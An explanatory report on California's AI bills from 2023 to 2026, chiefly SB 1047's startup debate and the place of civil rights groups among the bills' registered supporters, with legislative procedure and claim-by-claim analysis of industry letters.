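# Small business and civil rights arguments in California's AI bills, 2023 to 2026

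## Which California AI bills were fought over, and how does a bill pass or die there?

California's legislature, made up of an 80-member Assembly and a 40-member Senate, makes law for the state where much of the AI industry has its offices. In August 2024, San Francisco alone had 20 of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's list of promising private AI firms, according to KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*. Companies, unions and advocacy groups lobby hard over the legislature's bills. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, monitored nearly 100 bills during the 2025–2026 session. Since 2023, seven bills have drawn most of the argument over claims that AI rules would hurt startups and small firms, and that AI software will discriminate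 without them.

### Two families of bill

Two of the seven bills address catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The drafters identify these models by the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue. The concern is that such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

The other five deal with ordinary decisions about individual people. They apply to automated decision systems (ADS), which are software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human judgment about a person. Examples include software that scores prospective tenants or ranks job applicants. One bill's definition, given in CalMatters' database entry *AB 1018*, excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. Most of these bills apply only where an ADS contributes to a consequential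 decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), describes this as a decision that materially affects the necessities of a person's life, such as housing, education, employment and health care.

A developer makes an AI system, and a deployer uses it on people. If a dental office buys a résumé-ranking program to sort applicants for a receptionist's job, the software company that made it is the developer and the dental office is the deployer. The frontier bills target developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) analysis, AB 1018 places duties on both developers and deployers, which brings small firms into the argument as buyers of software as well as builders. Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, a trade group for app makers, told KQED that the AI revolution was as likely to be happening at "your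 local bike store" as in Microsoft's products, and urged lawmakers to think about tiny deployers as well as Google, Apple and Meta. Reed also made a point that opponents of these bills mention less often, that a tiny company can hold millions of people's records and ought to take that as seriously as a large one does.

In the table, AB stands for Assembly Bill and SB for Senate Bill, after the house where the bill starts.

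| Bill | Author | Year | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Wiener | 2024 | Require safety protocols and a shutdown capability for the costliest models | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Wiener | 2025 | Make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
| AB 331 | Bauer-Kahan | 2023 | Make developers and deployers assess decision tools for discrimination | Held in an Assembly committee, May 2023 |
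| AB 2930 | Bauer-Kahan | 2024 | Bar decision tools that pose a reasonable risk of discrimination | Shelved on the Senate floor, August 2024 |
| AB 1018 | Bauer-Kahan | 2025–26 | Give people notice and an appeal when an ADS contributes to an adverse decision | Passed the Assembly; no Senate floor vote |
| SB 7 | McNerney | 2025 | Limit employers' use of ADS to manage, discipline and fire workers | Vetoed, October 2025 |
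| SB 947 | McNerney | 2026 | Bar employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire | Signed, September 2026 |

Several of these bills are repeat attempts. AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018 are one author's three attempts to address the same problem. SB 947 followed SB 7, a different version that the governor vetoed the year before (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047.

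### Who fought over them

Three Democrats wrote the seven bills. Scott Wiener, who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, wrote both frontier bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assemblymember from Orinda, east of San Francisco, chaired the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which handled SB 1047 as well as her own AB 331 and AB 2930. The committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists all three. Jerry McNerney, a state senator and former member of Congress, wrote the two bills on AI in the workplace. Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019, decided whether to sign or veto the bills that reached him. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by the last of these decisions he was finishing his final scheduled session and was expected to run for president, and that unions had told him their support would depend partly on AI bills.

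The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main general business lobby, led the opposition to SB 947. It represents nearly 13,000 businesses that employ a quarter of the state's private workforce, according to CalChamber's *2025 Major Victories* (2026). California has about 15 million private jobs, so that averages nearly 300 employees per member. A few very large members could raise the average, and thousands of small firms may fall below it, but the Chamber plainly represents large employers too.

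TechNet is a trade association of technology companies, from startups to the largest in the industry. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in startups, which it and its allies call "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the biggest companies. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator that gives young companies money and training in return for shares. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both opposed SB 1047.

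On the other side, TechEquity is a California nonprofit that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers and renters. SEIU California is the state arm of the Service Employees International Union, whose members include janitors, care workers and public employees. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists SEIU California and TechEquity Action, TechEquity's lobbying arm, as the bill's source. In Sacramento, a bill's source, or sponsor, is the outside group that brings the idea to a legislator and then works to get it passed.

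These groups disagree about facts and about what kind of question a bill raises. Framing means presenting a bill as a question of one kind, such as small business survival, discrimination or public safety, so that some facts and interests count more than others. The two sides framed SB 947 differently. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, as saying that it and three others would "ensure human oversight over this technology". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, quotes CalChamber's argument that the bill had vague definitions and standards "that would create compliance problems for employers". Both statements could be true, but the first draws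 attention to whether a person checked a firing and the second to what the checking costs.

### From introduction to signature

A legislative session in California lasts two years, and a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second. A bill starts in its author's house, before a policy committee that covers its subject. Committee staff write an analysis, supporters and opponents testify, and the members vote. Some bills go to more than one policy committee. AB 331 passed the Assembly's privacy committee on April 11, 2023 and its judiciary committee a week later, both times by 8 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *AB 331*.

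A bill that would cost the state money goes next to the appropriations committee. If the cost exceeds a set amount, the committee moves the bill to its suspense file. The members later decide in one sitting, with little debate, which bills in the file advance. Even popular bills routinely go to the suspense file. In August 2024 KQED reported that six bills on generative AI were about to reach the Senate Appropriations Committee, that all six would probably go to the suspense file, and that the committee would decide on them on August 15.

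Bills that clear committee go to the floor, where the whole house votes. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, regardless of how many members vote. The Assembly passed AB 1018 on June 2, 2025, 50 to 16, with 13 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. A bill that passes then goes through the same steps in the other house. In the Senate that summer, AB 1018 passed the judiciary committee 11 to 2 and the appropriations committee 5 to 2.

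If the second house has changed the bill, the first house must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. In the Assembly, this also takes 41 votes, the number listed beside the bills in the California State Assembly's floor agenda, *Unfinished Business* (2026). On August 31, 2026, the last day of the session, the Senate passed AB 1331, a workplace surveillance bill, and the Assembly concurred the same day, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026). Hours later, the Assembly refused to concur in the Senate's changes to AB 1128, a bill on mobile home rents in the city of Torrance.

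The governor can then sign or veto the bill. At the end of the 2026 session Newsom had 30 days to do so, and any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature, according to WilmerHale. He signed SB 947 on the last day, September 30. Most bills signed that year take effect on January 1, 2027, according to CalChamber (2026). Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but in practice a California veto is final. The last entry in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, dated September 29, 2024, is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", and the legislature took no further action.

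### Dying without a no vote

Bauer-Kahan's three bills all stopped short of the governor, and none of them stopped because more legislators voted no than yes.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put AB 331 in its suspense file on May 17, 2023 and held it the next day. A held bill stays in the committee, so no member had to vote against AB 331 by name. The bill did not formally die until January 31, 2024, the constitutional deadline for leaving its first house. The Senate Appropriations Committee also held SB 1248, a 2026 bill on the use of ADS by state agencies, on May 14. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026), the bill had earlier received votes of 9 to 0 and 7 to 0, and no senator had opposed it in any recorded vote.

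AB 2930 got further. It had passed the Assembly and was waiting for a Senate floor vote when it went to the inactive file, a list of floor bills that the house has set aside, "at the request of Senator Umberg", according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*. This happened on August 31, 2024, the last day of the session, so it killed the bill. The request doesn't prove that Thomas Umberg opposed the bill, because an Assemblymember needs a senator to present a bill on the Senate floor, and that senator often makes such requests on the author's behalf.

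AB 1018 stalled twice. In the final hours of the 2025 sitting, in September, Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, holding it over to 2026. It sat in the inactive file until August 2026, when it returned in a much narrower form, as the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) describes. On August 30, with one day left in the session, the Senate gave it a second reading and ordered it to third reading, the stage at which senators debate and vote. The Assembly's official list of actions for August 31 has no entry for AB 1018, so nobody called it up, and the session ended with the bill still needing a Senate vote and a concurrence vote before it could go to the governor.

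A bill can also stop at concurrence. AB 1560, a lobbyist certification bill on the same list, passed the Senate 39 to 0 on August 31. In its last entry, it is back in the Assembly with concurrence pending.

Members can also block a bill by not voting. A bill needs 41 ayes to pass the Assembly, however many members vote no, so not voting hurts it as much as voting against it and spares the member from defending a no vote. Thirteen members did not vote on AB 1018 in 2025, though some may have been absent, which the tally doesn't show.

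### What an outsider can and cannot see

The public record of these fights is large. Staff analyses list a bill's sponsors, its earlier votes and, usually at the end, the registered positions of groups that have formally declared support or opposition. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, publishes hearing transcripts. Organizations that hire lobbyists file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State.

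Each of these sources has gaps. A registered position shows that a group took a side, but not how hard it worked, who asked it to sign or who funds it. Lobbying reports list an organization's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each, so they can't show what a company spent against AB 1018 alone. Staff analyses are careful, but the committee that produces one may be chaired by the bill's author, as was the case with the April 2024 analysis that called AB 2930 "a significant, meaningful attempt to set state policy."

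Votes are the firmest evidence of where legislators stand, but they can still mislead. CalChamber (2025) warns in the introduction to its 51st annual scorecard of legislators that no vote record can fully show a legislator's attitude and actions on business issues. This is even more true of bills that never got a final vote.

The largest gap in the record is what was said in private. When AB 1018 stalled in 2025, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) attributed the pause to a wish for more talks with interested parties and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that industry concerns had helped scuttle the bill. The CalMatters report carried by LAist mentioned both the governor and more than 70 opponents. These accounts are compatible but emphasize different causes,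 and the bill's official history can't show which mattered most because it lists only actions and dates.

Hidden money is even harder to trace. Astroturfing means presenting a campaign that an interested party organized or paid for as the spontaneous support of ordinary people or small firms. A software company would be astroturfing if it set up a website called Bakers Against the AI Bill, paid for its advertisements and left its own name off, even if some real bakers signed up and sincerely opposed the bill. If the company instead emailed its customers under its own name and asked them to call their senator, it would be doing grassroots lobbying, which is legal and common. Readers can't spot astroturfing from a list of registered positions, because the bakers' group would appear there under its own name like any other.

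## How did a bill on the costliest AI models become a fight about startups?

SB 1047 placed duties on companies that spent more than $100 million on the computing power for a single AI model. By August 2024, much of the debate over the bill was about startups. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, called it "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The June list of registered opponents in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) included the National Federation of Independent Business, a small business lobby, and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model.

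Opponents had presented a bill on catastrophic risk as a threat to the survival of small businesses. Some of their claims were false, but they also identified real gaps in the June text, most of which legislators closed in August. By then, members of Congress were repeating the startup argument.

### What the bill required, and of whom

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure this work in arithmetic operations. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Newsom covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers estimated that cost themselves, using average cloud prices when training began.

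The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two limits coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, estimated in June 2024 that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which implies that prices then were at or above that level.

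Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data, usually to make it better at a particular job. A fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right only if the starting model was covered, the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and those operations cost more than $10 million. Someone who fine-tuned a model counted as a developer, with a developer's duties, only if the fine-tuning met those thresholds.

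Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or an AI acting with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

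The bill also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance for the state Attorney General, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

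### The case against it

In June 2024 Y Combinator wrote to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the two Assembly committees then handling the bill, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 AI companies signed the letter. The signers objected that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, that its terms were vague and its compute threshold arbitrary, and that it would push innovation out of the state.

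The startup argument was about fixed costs. A company 1,000 times smaller does not pay 1,000 times less for a safety protocol, an audit or a legal opinion. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) contrasted big software companies and their "armies of lawyers" with startups that would have to pay outside counsel. NVCA (2024), the National Venture Capital Association, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that compliance has an "outsized impact" on small teams. In June, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, also called it regulatory capture. If these critics were right, the bill would have protected the strongest companies, its intended targets, from competition.

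The other half of the case was that startups depend on models published by bigger companies. A startup that can't afford to train a large model can download one whose weights a bigger company has published, fine-tune it and sell a product built on it. If the law led the bigger company to stop publishing, the startup would lose the model its product depends on. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and the ranking member of the House science committee, wrote in a letter to Wiener that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies have made them available (Lofgren 2024). Hers was the strongest of the arguments because it holds even if the bill covers no startups.

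Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported SB 1047 and that many opposed it, which weakened the claim that the bill protected incumbents. But a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its rivals more. Startups were divided over the bill. Several small AI companies registered their support, and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, also backed it, according to Fortune (2024).

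Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz point by point in a July 1 letter. He said he had contacted Y Combinator in 2023, before the bill existed, and was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. Andreessen Horowitz replied in its August 2 letter, and the two letters contain nearly every claim worth checking.

### Direct coverage

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "there is no carve out for startups," which was literally true. The bill set its thresholds in dollars and computing operations, so a company of 20 people with $300 million and plans for its own frontier model would have had the same obligations as Google. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, slightly overstated the case when he said without qualification that the bill did not apply to startups.

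But Andreessen Horowitz went much further. It wrote that even early-stage AI startups have training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million, and supported this by noting that many had raised more than that. However, the total a startup raises is different from the computing cost of training one model. The venture capital association wrote that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far in 2024, which comes to about $36 million each. Even if the average startup had spent all of that on a single training run, it would have been far below the $100 million threshold. A few startups had raised far more than the average, and they were the ones with reason to worry about the bill.

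Midha had asked whether the $100 million included data, salaries and the cost of human feedback. The June text had already settled most of this by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices. It was less clear whether the total included failed or preliminary runs, which a company near the threshold would have needed to know.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the law would cover "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it," because the bill's definition of "covered model derivatives" included copies modified in any way, with no minimum cost. This misreads the bill. Its duties fell on developers, defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the compute threshold. The derivative definition made the original developer responsible for modified copies but gave no duties to the people who modified them.

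Y Combinator's suggestion that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" is even harder to defend, because no ordinary program takes 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The claim that the bill directly covered startups was false for nearly all startups in California.

### Cheaper computing

Midha also argued that as algorithms improve and computing costs fall, models that use far fewer than 10^26 operations will match today's best, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". But those models would fall below the threshold, which is measured in operations. Falling prices would also raise the effective threshold, because the bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the price halves to 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a model of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and the effective threshold doubles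 to 2 × 10^26.

Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover a smartphone. The comparison fits a rule based only on computing power, but not this bill, which also had a $100 million spending threshold.

The firm's August letter also used the wrong threshold. It said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months before, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model. The three models it named, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, were trained from scratch, and the threshold for those was 10^26. According to Wiener's July letter, no publicly released model had reached it.

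The fine-tuning limit could still have become a problem for small firms. It had no dollar condition in the June text, and still had none on August 2. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could also reset the number of operations. It could not change the $100 million figure, but it could lower the fine-tuning limit far enough to cover small firms. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained why a regulator might want to. According to the committee, OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion. A tiny amount of fine-tuning might therefore make a safe model dangerous while staying far below a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.

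Andreessen Horowitz said that the Division would face "no requirements or guardrails". That was inaccurate, since the new limits had to reflect the scientific literature and target the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms, but these requirements were loose. The August amendments added a firm one, a $10 million condition for fine-tuning. Only the legislature could change that figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

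Part of the forecast still holds. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If spending grows fast enough, more companies will pass $100 million whatever happens to prices. But that doesn't mean many of them would be small.

### Open models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known version of the open model argument. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on August 6, Li (2024) said the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. A day later, Lofgren similarly wrote that "no entrepreneur would want to build a product around an AI system" if its developer could switch it off.

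Li wrote that the threshold caught models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million, but the text required both. Her objection to the kill switch was stronger than her critics allowed. In June the privacy committee had redefined "full shutdown" to mean stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", and Wiener said the amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. But Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the words "controlled by a developer" followed only the derivatives, so nothing limited "a covered model" in the same way.

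Wiener's reading was still the better one, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a developer doesn't control a copy on somebody else's computer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, read it the same way. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li's article, he told her that the shutdown rule didn't apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. But the drafting was loose. The enrolled bill says "a covered model controlled by a developer", and with that wording the fear of deleted downloads had no basis in the text.

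Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer can't know before training whether a model will be covered. But a company about to buy $100 million of computing would know that its model will be covered.

The duty of care was a more serious worry because a developer that released its weights would have had to consider what others might do with them, even if they removed the safeguards. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that neither a covered model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk, and made the original developer responsible for every version fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee's staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The August amendments softened the standard to "reasonable care" and excluded harms that the developer's creation or release of the model did not cause or materially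 enable.

Nobody can know whether a company such as Meta would have stopped publishing its largest models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's view that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening open development, and that the $10 million figure addressed concerns from the open-source community. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that the changes had reduced the harm but that compliance would remain a significant burden, because a company that releases its code can't track what others do to it. The prediction that open releases would largely stop is about a few large companies, and the amendments made it less plausible but didn't rule it out.

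### Prison and lawsuits

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The claim rested on a provision in the June text that required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

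Perjury requires a knowing lie, however, so a mistaken prediction would not qualify. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener replied, and he called the claim a scare tactic. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded the point, writing that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct." It now made a narrower complaint, that officers would have to swear to judgments about the size of hypothetical harms. They might hesitate to sign, or list every conceivable risk on a lawyer's advice, which would make the certificates useless. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, similarly asked in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how developers could swear to meet requirements that leading researchers interpreted differently.

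The claim that founders risked prison for other people's misuse of their models was false. The threat of prison could plausibly have made honest officers nervous, but only at companies with a covered model. The August amendments addressed both concerns by replacing the sworn certificate with an unsworn statement of compliance.

Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue over the bill's safety duties. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That reply is weak for harms such as mass casualties, because the victims have signed no contract. The firm was right, however, that the penalties and audit duties were new for covered developers. Wiener also overstated the limits on the state when he said it could sue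 only after a catastrophe, because the June text also allowed action over an imminent threat.

### Leaving California

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill, and that this created a "massive incentive to move this innovation out". It added that the state budget relies on capital gains taxes, so losing even a small number of startups would hurt (Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reprinted the passage). The venture capital association made the same point in nearly the same words in August.

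Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company would gain nothing by moving to Austin. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill didn't say this, and it was right that the definition of a developer mentions neither California nor doing business there. But the bill also contains no exemption for companies elsewhere, so its text doesn't support Y Combinator either. Andreessen Horowitz relied on a general presumption that state laws apply only within the state. The same letter argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a law that any company can escape by moving doesn't burden other states much. A court would have had to decide how far the law reached.

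Both sides cited history on whether companies would leave California. Wiener said people had predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law and that it never came. Andreessen Horowitz cited Tesla's headquarters, Apple's new campus in North Carolina, and tech job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. It also cited Meta and Apple holding back AI products in Europe, but that is evidence that companies withhold products from places with strict rules, not that they leave. None of these examples isolates the effect of a safety rule. The venture association's $31 billion arrived while SB 1047 was pending, but it proves little because investors may have expected the bill to fail. The exodus was a disputable forecast, and it went untested because Newsom vetoed the bill.

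### Twenty people and an open model

A startup with 20 employees that downloaded an open model in 2024, fine-tuned it for medical billing and sold the result to clinics would have had no duties under any version of the bill. The fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, and no released model met that definition.

The harder case is a few years later, when the open model it downloads is a covered one. Say the model has 400 billion weights, and the startup trains it on a million billing records of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token:

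6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 operations

That is about 1/6,000 of the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. It would cost around $5,000 at a dollar per 10^18 operations, and a good deal more in practice. To become a developer under the June 18 text, the startup would have had to process 12.5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as GPT-4 was reportedly trained on. That would cost about $30 million at the same rate.

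The bill's text before the June 18 hearing explicitly excluded the startup, because its definition of developer left out "an application developer using sourced models". It might still have affected the startup indirectly, because the original developer had to place "reasonable requirements" on people who built derivatives, presumably through license terms. The committee removed both provisions. Under the committee's text, the startup didn't need a protocol, audit, certificate or shutdown switch, because it was far below the limit. Its cloud provider didn't have to check its identity either, because that duty applied only to customers who used enough computing to train a covered model.

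Under the enrolled text the startup again had no duties, and the $10 million condition was a second reason why. The text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant the startup's version was no longer a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives didn't cover it either. That looks like a drafting slip, given how worried the committee had been about cheap fine-tuning.

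The startup could lose its supplier. If the original developer stopped publishing weights, the startup would have to rent a closed model, and a court order against that model's developer could cut off the service. Andreessen Horowitz raised this risk, and no amendment fully removed it.

### The amendments in order

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. These are the changes that bore on the startup argument.

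| When | Change | Complaint it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| By June 5 | Covered models must cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10^26 operations | Startups covered directly |
| By June 5 | No duty to shut down copies passed on under standard, non-negotiated licenses | Kill switch |
| June 18, Assembly privacy committee | Fine-tuning limit becomes 3 × 10^25 operations, in place of 25 percent of the original model's compute | Unclear responsibility for modified models |
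| June 18 | State may reset the compute limits from 2027, but not the $100 million | Arbitrary threshold |
| June 18 | Developers can no longer certify a model as harmless and skip most duties; outside audits become mandatory from 2028 | Impossible certification before training |
| By August 2 | Penalties become a share of computing cost, not of total development cost excluding labor | Excessive penalties |
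| August | Fine-tuning counts only above $10 million | Small fine-tuners covered later |
| August | Perjury provision goes; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Prison; impossible standard |
| August | Shutdown duty covers only models the developer controls | Kill switch |
| August | Frontier Model Division goes; safety protocols become exempt from public records requests | Unchecked regulator; leaked secrets |

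Some changes made the bill harder on developers. CalChamber had complained in June that to qualify for an exemption, developers had to judge a model's dangers before training it. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, so the full duties now applied to every covered model. The enrolled text also moved the start of mandatory audits up from 2028 to 2026.

The enrolled bill also dropped a provision that might have helped small firms. The June text had required developers who sold access to covered models, and cloud companies with large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, and had banned them from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. The enrolled bill did keep CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster meant partly for startups.

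### What opponents argued after the August changes

On August 15, eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as an unusual step into state politics. Soon afterward, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with substantial amendments. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). She cited Li, whose article described the bill before these amendments.

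Some opponents were relying on even older versions of the bill. The venture capital association's August 6 letter attacked a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a "hazardous capability". The June 5 text had already dropped that phrasing, and the privacy committee removed the whole concept two weeks later. The letter also described the Frontier Model Division as part of the Department of Technology, although the bill had moved it out of that department in June.

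Wiener (2024) had answered Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, repeating that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies" and that the shutdown duty ended when a model left its developer's possession. He also disputed her complaint that the bill had moved quickly. In her next letter, written with Eshoo to the Assembly speaker on August 19, Lofgren credited him with "great improvements" but still opposed the bill. The small business complaint in June had been that the bill covered too many companies, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) now objected that it covered too few. They wrote that supporters often said only a few major firms would have to comply, and that this was itself a danger because those firms could then influence the regulator to protect their power.

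*SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, repeated the earlier argument that it was uncertain which models the bill covered, since a state agency could still update the definition. The agency could change only the compute limits, so a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could be sure that this work would not bring it under the bill.

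Other opponents thought the state should not regulate the development of models at all, so they would have opposed SB 1047 whatever its cost threshold and whether or not any startup crossed it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter of August 27, made this objection while accepting that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith. Midha had made the same objection in June, when he called for "zero liability at the model layer".

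## What part did civil rights arguments play in the fights over frontier models?

Civil rights arguments played a small part in the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature's last analyses list no established civil rights organization among the registered supporters or opponents of either bill. Supporters mostly made public safety arguments. Equality came up in a plan for public computing and in one sentence of a warning from AI company employees. It also lay behind the complaint that catastrophic risk distracts lawmakers from harms people already suffer.

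### The supporters' lists

Senate staff last checked SB 1047's supporters on October 7, 2024, after the veto, and listed 43 names in the analysis that CalMatters publishes. The last Senate list for SB 53, in the California Senate Office of Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has 48. Sorted by type, the two lists look like this:

| Type of supporter | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
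| AI safety and AI policy groups | 17 | 21 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 7 |
| Labor unions | 1 | 3 |
| Economic justice and technology accountability groups | 1 | 4 |
| Children's, youth and women's groups | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy groups | 0 | 1 |
| Civil rights groups | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 0 |
| Faith groups | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Sorting the organizations takes some judgment, because a name like Momentum or Denizen gives little information about the organization. Moving the doubtful ones to another category would change a count by one or two.

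Here, a civil rights group is one whose main work is fighting discrimination. The closest match on SB 1047's list is the Latino Community Foundation, which funds Latino-led nonprofits. It is not on SB 53's list, where the closest match is All Girls Allowed, a charity with Christian roots that began as a campaign against China's one-child policy. A slightly different list, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds Rights4Girls, which campaigns against violence toward girls. The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund are on none of these lists.

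The Senate's final list of SB 1047's supporters and opponents probably understates the bill's support from labor and consumer groups. It omits SEIU California, TechEquity and Consumer Watchdog, which the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed as supporters in July 2024. The final list matches the Senate's own list from May except for one addition, the Latino Community Foundation, so staff may have missed other groups that registered with the Assembly. The three groups could have changed their minds, but SEIU and TechEquity backed SB 53 a year later, which makes a clerical omission more likely. The final list also puts the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce on both sides of the bill.

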